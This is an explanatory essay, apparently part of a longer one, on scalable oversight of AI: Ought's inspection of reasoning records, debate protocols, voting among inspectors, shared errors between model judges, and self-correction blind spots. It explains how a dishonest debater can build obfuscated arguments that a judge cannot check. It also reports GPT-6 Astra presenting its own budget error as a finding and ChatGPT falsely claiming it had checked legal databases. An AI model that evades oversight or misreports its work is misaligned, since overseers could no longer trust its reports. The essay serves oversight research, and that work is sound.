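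Ought (2020) reports a simpler experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Nobody questioned the experts, and none of them played a malicious character, but an expert whose claim was false still argued for it.

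Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence, which is close to an inference check. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid. Ought analysed 49 claims with 2,722 judgements. With two levels of argument, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. When people saw only the claim, their guesses were no better than chance.

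The result is weaker than it looks, because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. With other reasonable cut-offs, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed about the same step, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. The results also don't show that two levels of argument worked better than one. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they chose claims that suited a two-level argument.

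The errors show what a step-by-step inspection can miss. At one setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic approach to history, not its politics.

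The opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no passage in the review stated the flaw directly. Ought suggested letting these experts make their own claims and giving judges simpler steps, but had not yet tried either change.

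## Computations too large to check step by step

Ought's film-review arguments had at most two levels, so people could judge every step. A tree with thousands of workspaces needs many more inspectors, who have to divide the inspection much as the workers divided the question. The inspectors may then fail in the same ways as the workers.

Reflection may itself require a computation too large to trust, which Ought calls a possible bootstrapping issue. Whether this happens depends on how large a computation can get before it needs reflection and how large a computation reflection requires. Suppose a system works well up to 500 workspaces, and larger trees start to fail in ways that no single worker can see. If a good inspection takes 200 workspaces, the system can diagnose those failures. If it takes 2,000, the inspection is itself large enough to fail, and the builder has little reason to trust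 its report. More computing power doesn't help, because an inspection of that size would still be unreliable. Ought treats the two sizes as an empirical question and gives no estimate of either.

The difficulty may also be circular. A system that could reason about large computations could use that ability to improve how it splits up problems. But it also has to split up the task of inspecting those computations, and if it splits problems up badly, the inspection will be bad too.

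### The cost of reading everything

The simplest way to inspect the ten-level tree is to assign one inspector to each of the 1,023 workspaces and then merge their reports in pairs. Merging them into a single report takes 1,022 more workspaces, for a total of 2,045. Inspecting that inspection the same way takes 4,089 workspaces, and inspecting the second inspection takes 8,177. The work nearly doubles each time, so the builder eventually has to accept a report that nobody has inspected.

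The size of an inspection depends heavily on how many workspaces one inspector can read. If she can read ten workspaces or ten reports at once, the first inspection needs only 117 workspaces (103 + 11 + 2 + 1) and the second needs 15. But her context must then be about ten times as large as a worker's, which makes context rot more likely.

Merging also works better for some questions than others. Budgets can be added, so a short report from each branch is enough. A contradiction between two distant workspaces is harder to find, because each report may leave out the detail that conflicts with the other. Checking every pair of workspaces would take 522,753 comparisons.

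Reading a random sample takes much less work. If one of the 1,023 workspaces contains a fault, a sample of 50 includes it about 5% of the time. If ten contain faults, the sample includes at least one of them about 39% of the time. The inspectors would have to read 972 of the 1,023 workspaces for a 95% chance of finding a single fault.

Sampling is better for estimating how common faults are. If all 50 workspaces in the sample are sound, the builder can be about 95% confident that fewer than 60 of the 1,023 are faulty. This is reassuring if the final answer would be the same despite 60 faults, as the result of a lopsided vote might be, but it is little use if a single fault is enough to make the answer wrong.

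### Debate as a guide to where to look

A top-down search avoids most of this reading, but at each level somebody has to know which sub-answer is wrong. In debate, AI models supply that knowledge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in short statements. After a fixed number of turns, a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

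In recursive debate, one model, usually called Alice, defends an answer, and another, Bob, attacks it. Suppose Alice claims that 351 × 5019 is 1,535,814. She has to give the sub-answers that support this, and Bob challenges one of them, that 50 × 5019 is 25,095. The judge checks only that sub-answer, and whoever is right about it wins the debate. In the ten-level tree, the two models would follow one path of ten workspaces, and the judge could ignore the other 1,013.

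*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of true-or-false operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong. The judge then has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, where s is the number of operations. For about 1,000 operations this comes to 13 bits, of which ten identify the operation Bob chose, one gives Alice's result for it, and two give its inputs.

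This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds an error if there is one. Irving and colleagues made the same assumption in their original result, which shows that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time.

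### Holding debaters to what they said

Tests with people were less successful. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers in front of a judge who didn't. One puzzle asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even capable judges who spent about an hour were unreliable, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from weak points.

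The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, the debaters break their arguments into two to four short claims and raise objections, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. The judge decides the whole debate based on the final round.

This made it harder to change the subject, but short claims are often ambiguous. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5, and two between 5 and 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Her second sub-claim is true only if "between" includes 5, in which case she has counted 5 twice. If Bob attacks that sub-claim, she can say that 5 is included, and if he instead objects that she counted 5 twice, she can say that it is excluded.

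Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The system saves a copy of each debater each time it makes a statement. Bob can later ask the saved copy of Alice what "between" meant and show the reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob has attacked, so Alice has to settle on one meaning in advance or risk contradicting herself.

A system that keeps a good record of its steps already has most of what cross-examination requires, because it can give the same model the context it had at an earlier step and ask it a new question. Nobody can do this with a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggested bringing in a teammate who has read the debate only up to the statement in question, though they had not tested this. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long proofs, again assuming that the debaters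 have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

A real debater in Bob's position sometimes can't find the flaw. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water would have to squirt equally far from both, or somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, seemed to show that water squirted farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where.

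In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described obfuscated arguments as a general problem. Such an argument has a flaw somewhere among its many steps, but nobody can say which step is flawed, even if both debaters know that the conclusion is false.

One example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But the honest debater can't reliably say which one without being able to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers this large.

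If an argument has 100 steps and one flaw that neither debater can locate, Bob has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the flaw by challenging a step at random. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and sides with Alice. The judge would have to check 50 different steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw, so debate here is no better than sampling steps at random.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say that about any honest argument of 100 steps. Whether the argument is honest or flawed, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who doubts it but can't point to a flaw.

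Dishonest debaters can produce such arguments without knowing where the flaw will be. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She asserts both A and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, and she doesn't need to know which. Barnes and Christiano show how to keep splitting the claims so that exactly one is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a randomly chosen one is false with probability 1/1,024.

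Larger errors can go undetected in a similar way. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who can count small sets exactly but can only estimate larger ones. Suppose Alice claims that a forest has 64 more trees than it does. Each time she divides the forest in half, she splits the excess between the halves. After ten divisions there are 1,024 plots. If her counts for about 64 of them are one tree too high, a random path ends at a wrong count only about 1 time in 16.

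Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the problem might be less severe than it looks. But honest arguments were long too. Two that they only partly wrote out already contained 20 to 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. If each of 30 independent claims has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%.

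Amplification has the same problem. In a comment on the post, Barnes explains that a worker may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. It isn't always possible to tell the resulting tree of sub-questions from a good one without unpacking all of it.

A complete record lets inspectors look anywhere in the tree, because the system has already unpacked it, but they may still be unable to judge the answers at the bottom. Some computations also have no complete record that a person could follow. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system may have a short way of reaching an answer that only another AI can judge, while the version that people could judge is too long to write out.

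Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They doubted that many important decisions could be justified by either kind of argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) develops a form of debate for robust arguments. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, now called the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to say where the flaw is. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that sub-claim, and in the last round a human judges who was right.

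In the argument with 100 steps and one hidden flaw, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. Suppose Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 points if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. If she can't tell the steps apart, her average score is:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice can gain only by knowing more than Bob about which steps are true, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a programmer reviewing someone else's code, who finds it hard to spot a bug by reading but easier to estimate where bugs are likely and ask the author for tests.

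Bob also has to be consistent from one round to the next. Suppose he says that a conclusion is almost certainly false, then says that each of the 100 steps leading to it is 99% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 37%, which conflicts with his earlier statement. Bob therefore gives probabilities for combinations of answers, which lets him say that exactly one step is false without saying which. The rules compare his earlier probability for a claim with what his new probabilities imply about it. Alice scores points if she correctly predicts the direction of a discrepancy. The possible scores grow each round so that Bob can't gain by misjudging an honest argument early and correcting himself later.

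Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this game. An honest Alice who can answer all the sub-questions, and whose argument is robust enough, can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. Here d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Against any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who uses moderately more computation than she does and limits her average score:

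Alice's average score ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

η is a small margin that Bob can reduce by doing more work. Together, the two results mean that Alice earns most by answering correctly, if Bob responds well to her strategy. They don't guarantee that the judge will be right about each particular question.

The margin η has to be very small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256 of a point, so η must be well below that for her score to be a useful measure of her accuracy. The limit on Bob's work grows with 1/η² and contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. That factor is 128 for two sub-claims and more than 10 billion for ten, so a long argument would have to be split into a few sub-claims at a time, over many steps.

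The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy. It builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate would be useful. It shows that Bob has a good strategy that takes fairly little computation, but training might not find it.

### Which arguments are stable enough

The result for an honest Alice depends on stability, which limits how much small errors in the sub-answers affect the conclusion. An argument step is ρ-stable if, when each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake and are now coauthors.

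Suppose a claim is supported by 99 scientific papers, and Alice says which of them are correct and agree with it. The sensitivity ρ depends on how the papers support the claim.

| Rule for accepting the claim | Papers Alice counts in favour | How many must be wrong to change the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers must support it | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| A majority must support it | 50 | 1 | 50 |
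| A majority must support it | 66 | 17 | About 4 |

In the last case, a false conclusion requires at least 17 false sub-claims among the 66, so checking one at random finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Ten random checks find at least one about 95% of the time. In the other two cases, the argument can depend on a single paper, and the inspector may have to check nearly all the papers.

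Arithmetic is a bad case because the product in the running example is right only if every part of the sum is right, apart from errors that happen to cancel. Long mathematical proofs are similar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof-checking program such as Lean verify mathematical sub-claims and reserving prover-estimator debate for less exact evidence.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. This makes the method less useful, but an honest Bob can still beat false arguments. Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol can't do that when both are unstable, so part of their problem remains unsolved.

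### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and she loses at once if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At the bottom, a person judges one claim.

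Bob doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false. If Alice's claim is false and ρ is the limit, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false sub-claim at each level, and so at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching her after d levels. With three levels, 99 sub-claims at each step and ρ = 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate 191 times, with one human judgement each time, would catch a false answer at least 95% of the time. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements.

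This protocol works for each question, whereas the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

Calculating ρ could help with reflection even without a debate. An inspector can work out how sensitive a workspace is from its sub-answers and the rule for combining them, without knowing whether the sub-answers are true. She could then check the stable parts of a record at random and fully inspect only the workspaces where one error would change the result. However, workers don't always state such a rule. A reply like "B seems better overall" would have to be more explicit before anyone could calculate its sensitivity.

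Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. The number of judgements must grow in proportion to ρ^d, even when the checker can see the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob.

Suppose every answer in the ten-level tree depends on both of its sub-answers being right, and people can directly judge only the 512 answers in the bottom row. Then ρ is 2 and there are nine splits, which gives 2⁹ = 512. To be right at least 95% of the time, the checker needs at least 461 human judgements, so the complete record saves very little. The earlier search needed only 18 truth checks because its inspector could also judge the answers higher up.

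The proof treats people's judgements as unrelated answers from a black box, so a method that used a known pattern in them might need fewer judgements. Bob might also be able to exploit the fact that Alice's computing power, like his, is limited. Li and colleagues leave both possible improvements open.

### Evidence from AI debates

Experiments with language models have given mixed support to debate in general. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people, but not weaker models acting as judges, overcome mistaken prior beliefs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges. It tests debate as a way of scoring answers for training, where the judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument.

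The same paper describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight as games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but all four methods did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave testing the ideas behind prover-estimator debate in practice to future experiments. They suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy. His probabilities could come from asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting its answers.

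*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Li and colleagues point to a similar process in mathematics, during the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism.

All these protocols need somebody who can judge the final small claim. In research, that claim might be about how much weight to give an experiment, and experts may disagree about it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting a task is useful if people can judge the pieces more accurately than the whole, but describes how often this is true in AI alignment research as an open question. A stable argument can tolerate some wrong judgements, but if the judge and both debaters share the same mistaken belief, checking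 more claims won't reveal it.

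## How far a system can be trusted to check itself

When every part of a system uses the same language model, the inspectors are copies of the workers. An inspector can still be useful because it reads a record it didn't produce, gets a narrower question than the worker had, and may avoid a slip the worker made by chance. But it has the same knowledge and misconceptions as the worker. It will probably notice a dropped zero. If the model has learned a false rule for multiplying by 50, however, the inspector will apply the same rule and approve the answer.

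### Repetition and voting

The more a system delegates, the more likely it is that some worker fails, so Ought wants to increase reliability along with capability. Christiano's proposal, reliability amplification, combines several workers into a group that fails less often than any one of them.

The system gives three workers the same question, lets them talk, and has each propose an answer. Each worker then votes for every proposal she approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Suppose each worker fails independently 5% of the time. In 0.7% of cases at least two of the three fail, and the group probably fails too. In another 13.5%, exactly one fails, and the result depends on whether the other two can recognise a bad proposal. If they can't, the group is no more reliable than a single worker. If they recognise it half the time, the group fails about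 3% of the time, and if they always recognise it, the group fails about 0.7% of the time.

Truth checks are an easier case because each has one right answer, so two sound inspectors agree without discussion and outvote the third. The top-down search of the ten-level tree needed up to 18 truth checks in a row. The chance that all 18 are right depends on how many inspectors vote on each check and whether their errors are independent.

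| Errors | One inspector | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of checks, all independent | 40% | 88% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% of checks, of which 3 points are errors that all copies share | 40% | 57% | 58% | 58% |

In the second row, almost all the benefit comes from the first two extra inspectors. All the copies are wrong on the same 3% of checks, so voting can't raise the chance of passing 18 checks without an error above 0.97^18, or 58%. Voting increases the error rate on questions that each copy is more likely to get wrong than right. If each copy gets a yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

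Open-ended questions cause more trouble. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If workers pick at random and can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. A bad worker who is much more capable than the others may also persuade them. In a long task, workers may have different plans, so choosing one worker's first step commits the group to a plan that the others can't continue. Christiano proposes that the workers develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. Ought's workspaces come close to this, since a new person can already continue the work in one by reading its text.

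Voting takes time that the workers could have spent on the question, so it makes the group less capable, while delegation makes it more capable and less reliable. Suppose a round of delegation adds 3 units of capability and makes failure ten times as likely, and a round of voting removes 1 unit and makes failure a tenth as likely. One round of each leaves reliability where it was and gains 2 units. If voting removed 4 units, the system would lose ground each time. Christiano's general condition is:

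Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Delegation adds Δ′ to capability but multiplies the failure rate by R′, while voting subtracts Δ from capability and divides the failure rate by R. Christiano thinks it plausible, but not certain, that some method meets the condition.

Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* describes a simpler method for language models. Several checkers vote on a draft, and the system regenerates it until enough of them approve. The builder chooses the settings that reach a target failure rate at the lowest cost.

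When checkers share errors, more bad drafts can get through than a calculation that assumes independent errors predicts. Suppose 10% of drafts are bad, each checker approves 90% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones, and a draft needs three approvals out of three. With independent errors, about 0.1% of the accepted drafts are bad. If one bad draft in 20 instead fools every checker, and the checkers treat the rest as before, 0.9% of the accepted drafts are bad. Requiring ten approvals out of ten raises this to 1.6%, because the extra checkers reject many good drafts but none of the bad drafts that fool every checker.

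### Models that make the same mistakes

A builder might hope to avoid shared errors by using another company's model as the inspector. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how different such models really are. Their measure builds on an earlier one, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

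Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models were each right on 90% of questions and their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and considers the probability each model gives to each option.

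Nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions without an answer key. The same models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate each one was and how similar it was to each judge.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice questions (51% of the time, compared with 41%). Across all the judges, similarity still correlated with score after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. A likely explanation is that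 a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

Goel and colleagues also compared the mistakes of 130 models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this. The best models of 2026 are far stronger than any of the 130, so the trend may have changed, but a builder can't assume that two leading models have independent errors just because different companies made them.

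Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a related bias in language models towards their own work. They note that some leaderboards try to avoid this bias by leaving the judge's own model out of the ranking. An inspector with this bias would be poorly suited to choosing between an old reply and a revised one if its own model wrote only one of them.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six current models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra made an error it should have been able to catch. It ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too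 low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An inspector who could see the budgets, and that the failed runs had used them up, would have had enough information to reject this conclusion, which she might have accepted from the results alone.

### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model sometimes leaves an error in its own answer uncorrected even though it has the knowledge to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives the example of a model that has begun its reply to "What is 1 + 1?" with the answer 3. The model may stop there, but if the same wrong answer appears in the user's message, it points out that the sum is 2.

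Tsui tested this on 14 open models that don't reason at length before replying. The errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in competition maths, and each appeared once in the user's message and once at the start of the model's own reply. The size of the blind spot is:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

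If a model recovers from 60% of the errors in users' messages and from 15% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot in Tsui's experiment was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The usual collections of example replies contain almost no cases of a writer correcting their own mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, and training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

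An inspector in Ought's design should mostly avoid the blind spot, because she reads the workspace as somebody else's text. Tsui similarly suggests passing one agent's output to another. A worker who reconsiders her own reply in the same workspace is more prone to it, so builders using models without long reasoning have good reason to put each check in a new workspace.

The gain in practice is probably much smaller than 64.5% suggests, because Tsui planted those errors and many were easy to correct. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, and another copy of the same model can't fix errors of that kind.

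### Whether a critique is easier to judge than an answer

There is also a case for optimism, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and a critique makes checking easier still by pointing to the steps that matter. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is also easier than writing one.

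Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered directly. Others saw two people's answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Another person then saw both answers and two critiques before answering. That last answer takes about as much work as five separate answers, so the researchers compared it with a majority vote of five people.

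| Questions | One person | Vote of five people | Person who read two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| School maths | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Patterns in figures | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

Much of the improvement over one person came from having more people, since voting alone produced more than half of it in all five sets. The critiques added to the improvement in every set, most clearly in maths, where they gained between five and six questions out of 64, compared with only one for patterns in figures. Wen and colleagues tried another level of critique on two sets, which raised accuracy to 93.8% in maths and 67.2% in English.

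People could also improve on a model that was more accurate than they were. On a harder set of maths questions, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers were right 68.8% of the time, and those who also read the model's critiques were right 70.3%. With a further level of critique, accuracy fell to 65.6%. People inspect answers very differently from a language model, which may be why they could help here despite being less accurate on their own.

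Models gained much less from criticising their own answers. In most of the tests, their critiques were hardly more accurate than their first answers. Wen and colleagues tested two models more closely on questions that each model sometimes got right, but less than 70% of the time. When Qwen2.5-14B was given one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. When it was given two wrong answers, it gave the right answer 1.1% of the time. For Gemma 2 9B the figures were 42.3% and 13.6%. Adding levels of critique didn't help when both original answers were wrong. After three levels, Gemma was right in only 2.7% of these cases.

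Both of these models are small and old. Models can be trained to be strict critics, like the judges Moshkov and colleagues used for olympiad proofs, but those judges also rejected most of the correct proofs in a difficult test. Critiques seem most useful when at least one answer or critique contains the right idea and the inspector can recognise it. If every copy makes the same mistake, the next critic has only wrong answers to choose from.

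### A dispute about human reflection

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people. Hilary Kornblith argues that reflecting on a belief usually makes a person more confident without making her more accurate, and he calls the process "almost useless for improving our reliability" (quoted in Nagel 2024, *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*).

*On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) sets out and answers the two main parts of Kornblith's case. One part relies on evidence that people don't know why they believe what they do. In a 1977 experiment, shoppers chose the stockings at the right end of a display four times as often as those at the left end, but explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. Ambardekar replies that a person can check a belief without knowing where it came from. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict, and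 the answer depends only on the evidence. An inference check likewise doesn't require the inspector to know how the worker arrived at her reply.

Kornblith also argues that reflection seldom changes people's minds for the better. Ambardekar agrees that reflection is worthwhile only if it does, but points out that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone and may not apply to people who give each other reasons and objections. Ambardekar argues only that Kornblith hasn't shown reflection to be unreliable overall, and doesn't try to show that it is reliable.

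Nagel gives an example of solitary reflection going wrong in a language model. In 2023 a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had given him was real. It replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in two legal databases. The case didn't exist, and ChatGPT had no access to either database. Nagel explains that the model's description of the case became part of the text it was continuing, which made it more likely to keep supporting the case than to retract it.

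A group of inspectors looks more like Ambardekar's social reflection, except that copies of one model mostly share the same knowledge and mistakes, while people in a discussion usually differ in both. When the copies share an error, their discussion is closer to one person reconsidering a question alone.

### Tests for an inspector

A builder can measure some of this before relying on an inspector, for example by planting faults. She takes records of sound computations, changes a reply in each, and counts how often the inspector finds the false reply. If she changes 250,950 to 25,095, she also has to redo the replies that relied on it. Otherwise the top worker's answer won't follow from the sub-answers, and an inspector could notice the mismatch without recognising the false reply. Tsui's method is a useful model, in which GPT-4.1 wrote errors into correct solutions to school maths problems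 and Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed that each error led to a wrong answer.

The builder can also show the inspector the same faulty reply twice, presented once as its own earlier reply and once as another system's. If the inspector catches the fault much more often when the reply is presented as another system's, it has Tsui's blind spot, and the system should always present records as someone else's work.

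Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones, or can contain clues unrelated to the error, as Xu and Gao found in artificial failures of AI agents. The builder therefore also needs natural faults. To collect them, she can run the system on questions with known answers and have people find the faulty workspace whenever the final answer is wrong. This is slow, and small samples give only rough estimates. If the inspector finds 80 of 100 faults, its true detection rate could reasonably be from 71% to 87%.

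The same set of natural faults shows whether a different model is worth adding. Suppose model A misses 30 of 100 faults and model B misses 40.

| Inspectors | Faults that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Model A | 30 |
| Model A and a second copy of A | 27 |
| Model B | 40 |
| Models A and B | 18 |

B catches fewer faults than A's copy does alone, but A and B together catch more than A and its copy. On the simpler similarity measure described earlier, A scores 0.86 with its copy, which also misses 30 faults, and 0.26 with B. The builder should choose a second inspector by the faults it catches that the first one misses, not by its score on a general benchmark. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that stronger models trained on weaker models' labels improved more when the two models' mistakes were less alike.

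Adding an inspector also adds false alarms. If each of two inspectors independently flags 5% of sound workspaces, and the system investigates anything that either of them flags, it will investigate nearly 10% of the sound workspaces. The builder therefore has to test inspectors on sound workspaces as well as on ones with planted faults, because an inspector that flags everything would find every planted fault.

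Wen and colleagues' results for two models show why one of these rates is not enough. When both of the answers it was given were right, Gemma 2 9B still gave a wrong answer 35.7% of the time, while Qwen2.5-14B did so only 1.6% of the time. But Qwen almost never gave a right answer when both were wrong, so its low error rate seems to come mostly from repeating whatever the two answers agreed on, rather than from checking them well.

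To be 95% confident that an inspector flags fewer than 1% of sound workspaces, the builder needs to test it on about 300 sound workspaces and get no false alarms. A correct final answer isn't enough to show that a workspace is sound, because errors can cancel out. Someone has to check every workspace, or the questions have to be ones that a program can check, such as arithmetic.

The builder can test the inspector only on questions that people or programs can already answer, whereas the system is most useful on questions they can't. She can get some warning of how it will do on those by sorting the test questions by difficulty. If the inspector finds 95% of the faults in easy questions, 85% in medium ones and 70% in hard ones, she should expect it to do worse still on questions too hard to include in the test. Sorting won't reveal a mistake that she shares with the model, because she would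 have marked that record as sound.

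## Steps hidden inside a trained model

Even a reliable inspector can judge only what is recorded, and much of a language model's computation isn't. Suppose a model is asked which of the council's two pumps, A or B, is easier to repair. The evidence is evenly balanced, but the model read many advertisements for B during training and now favours it. It replies "B" and explains that B has fewer moving parts, which is true. If it had favoured A, it could have written that A's spare parts are cheaper. The reply passes an inference check, because a sensible person could have reached the same conclusion. Removing sources and rerunning the step doesn't reveal the advertisements' influence, because they aren't among the documents the model opened.

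Human workers have unwritten reasons too, but these vary from person to person. If one model does all the work, the same preference can affect every workspace, and the inspectors may share it.

### What distillation leaves out

Distillation can remove most of the tree from the record. Instead of starting a ten-level tree of 1,023 workspaces, the top worker can put her two sub-questions to a model trained to answer as a nine-level tree would. The record then contains three workspaces, and nobody creates the other 1,020. A truth check can still reveal that one of the model's replies is wrong, but the search has to stop there because the reply has no sub-answers to check.

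Keeping the records from training would help only a little. Ought points out that a model can't learn to imitate the tree's individual steps, because the tree is exponentially large and has to remain implicit. In each round, the system runs only a small tree whose lower workers are models from the round before. An inspector could also have the model split the question again and answer the pieces. The new tree would show one way to justify the answer, but the model may have reached its original answer differently.

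Ought therefore expected that, in distillation, the slower system would have to inspect the fast model's internals as well as supply answers for it to imitate, to verify that the fast model had learned the intended behaviour.

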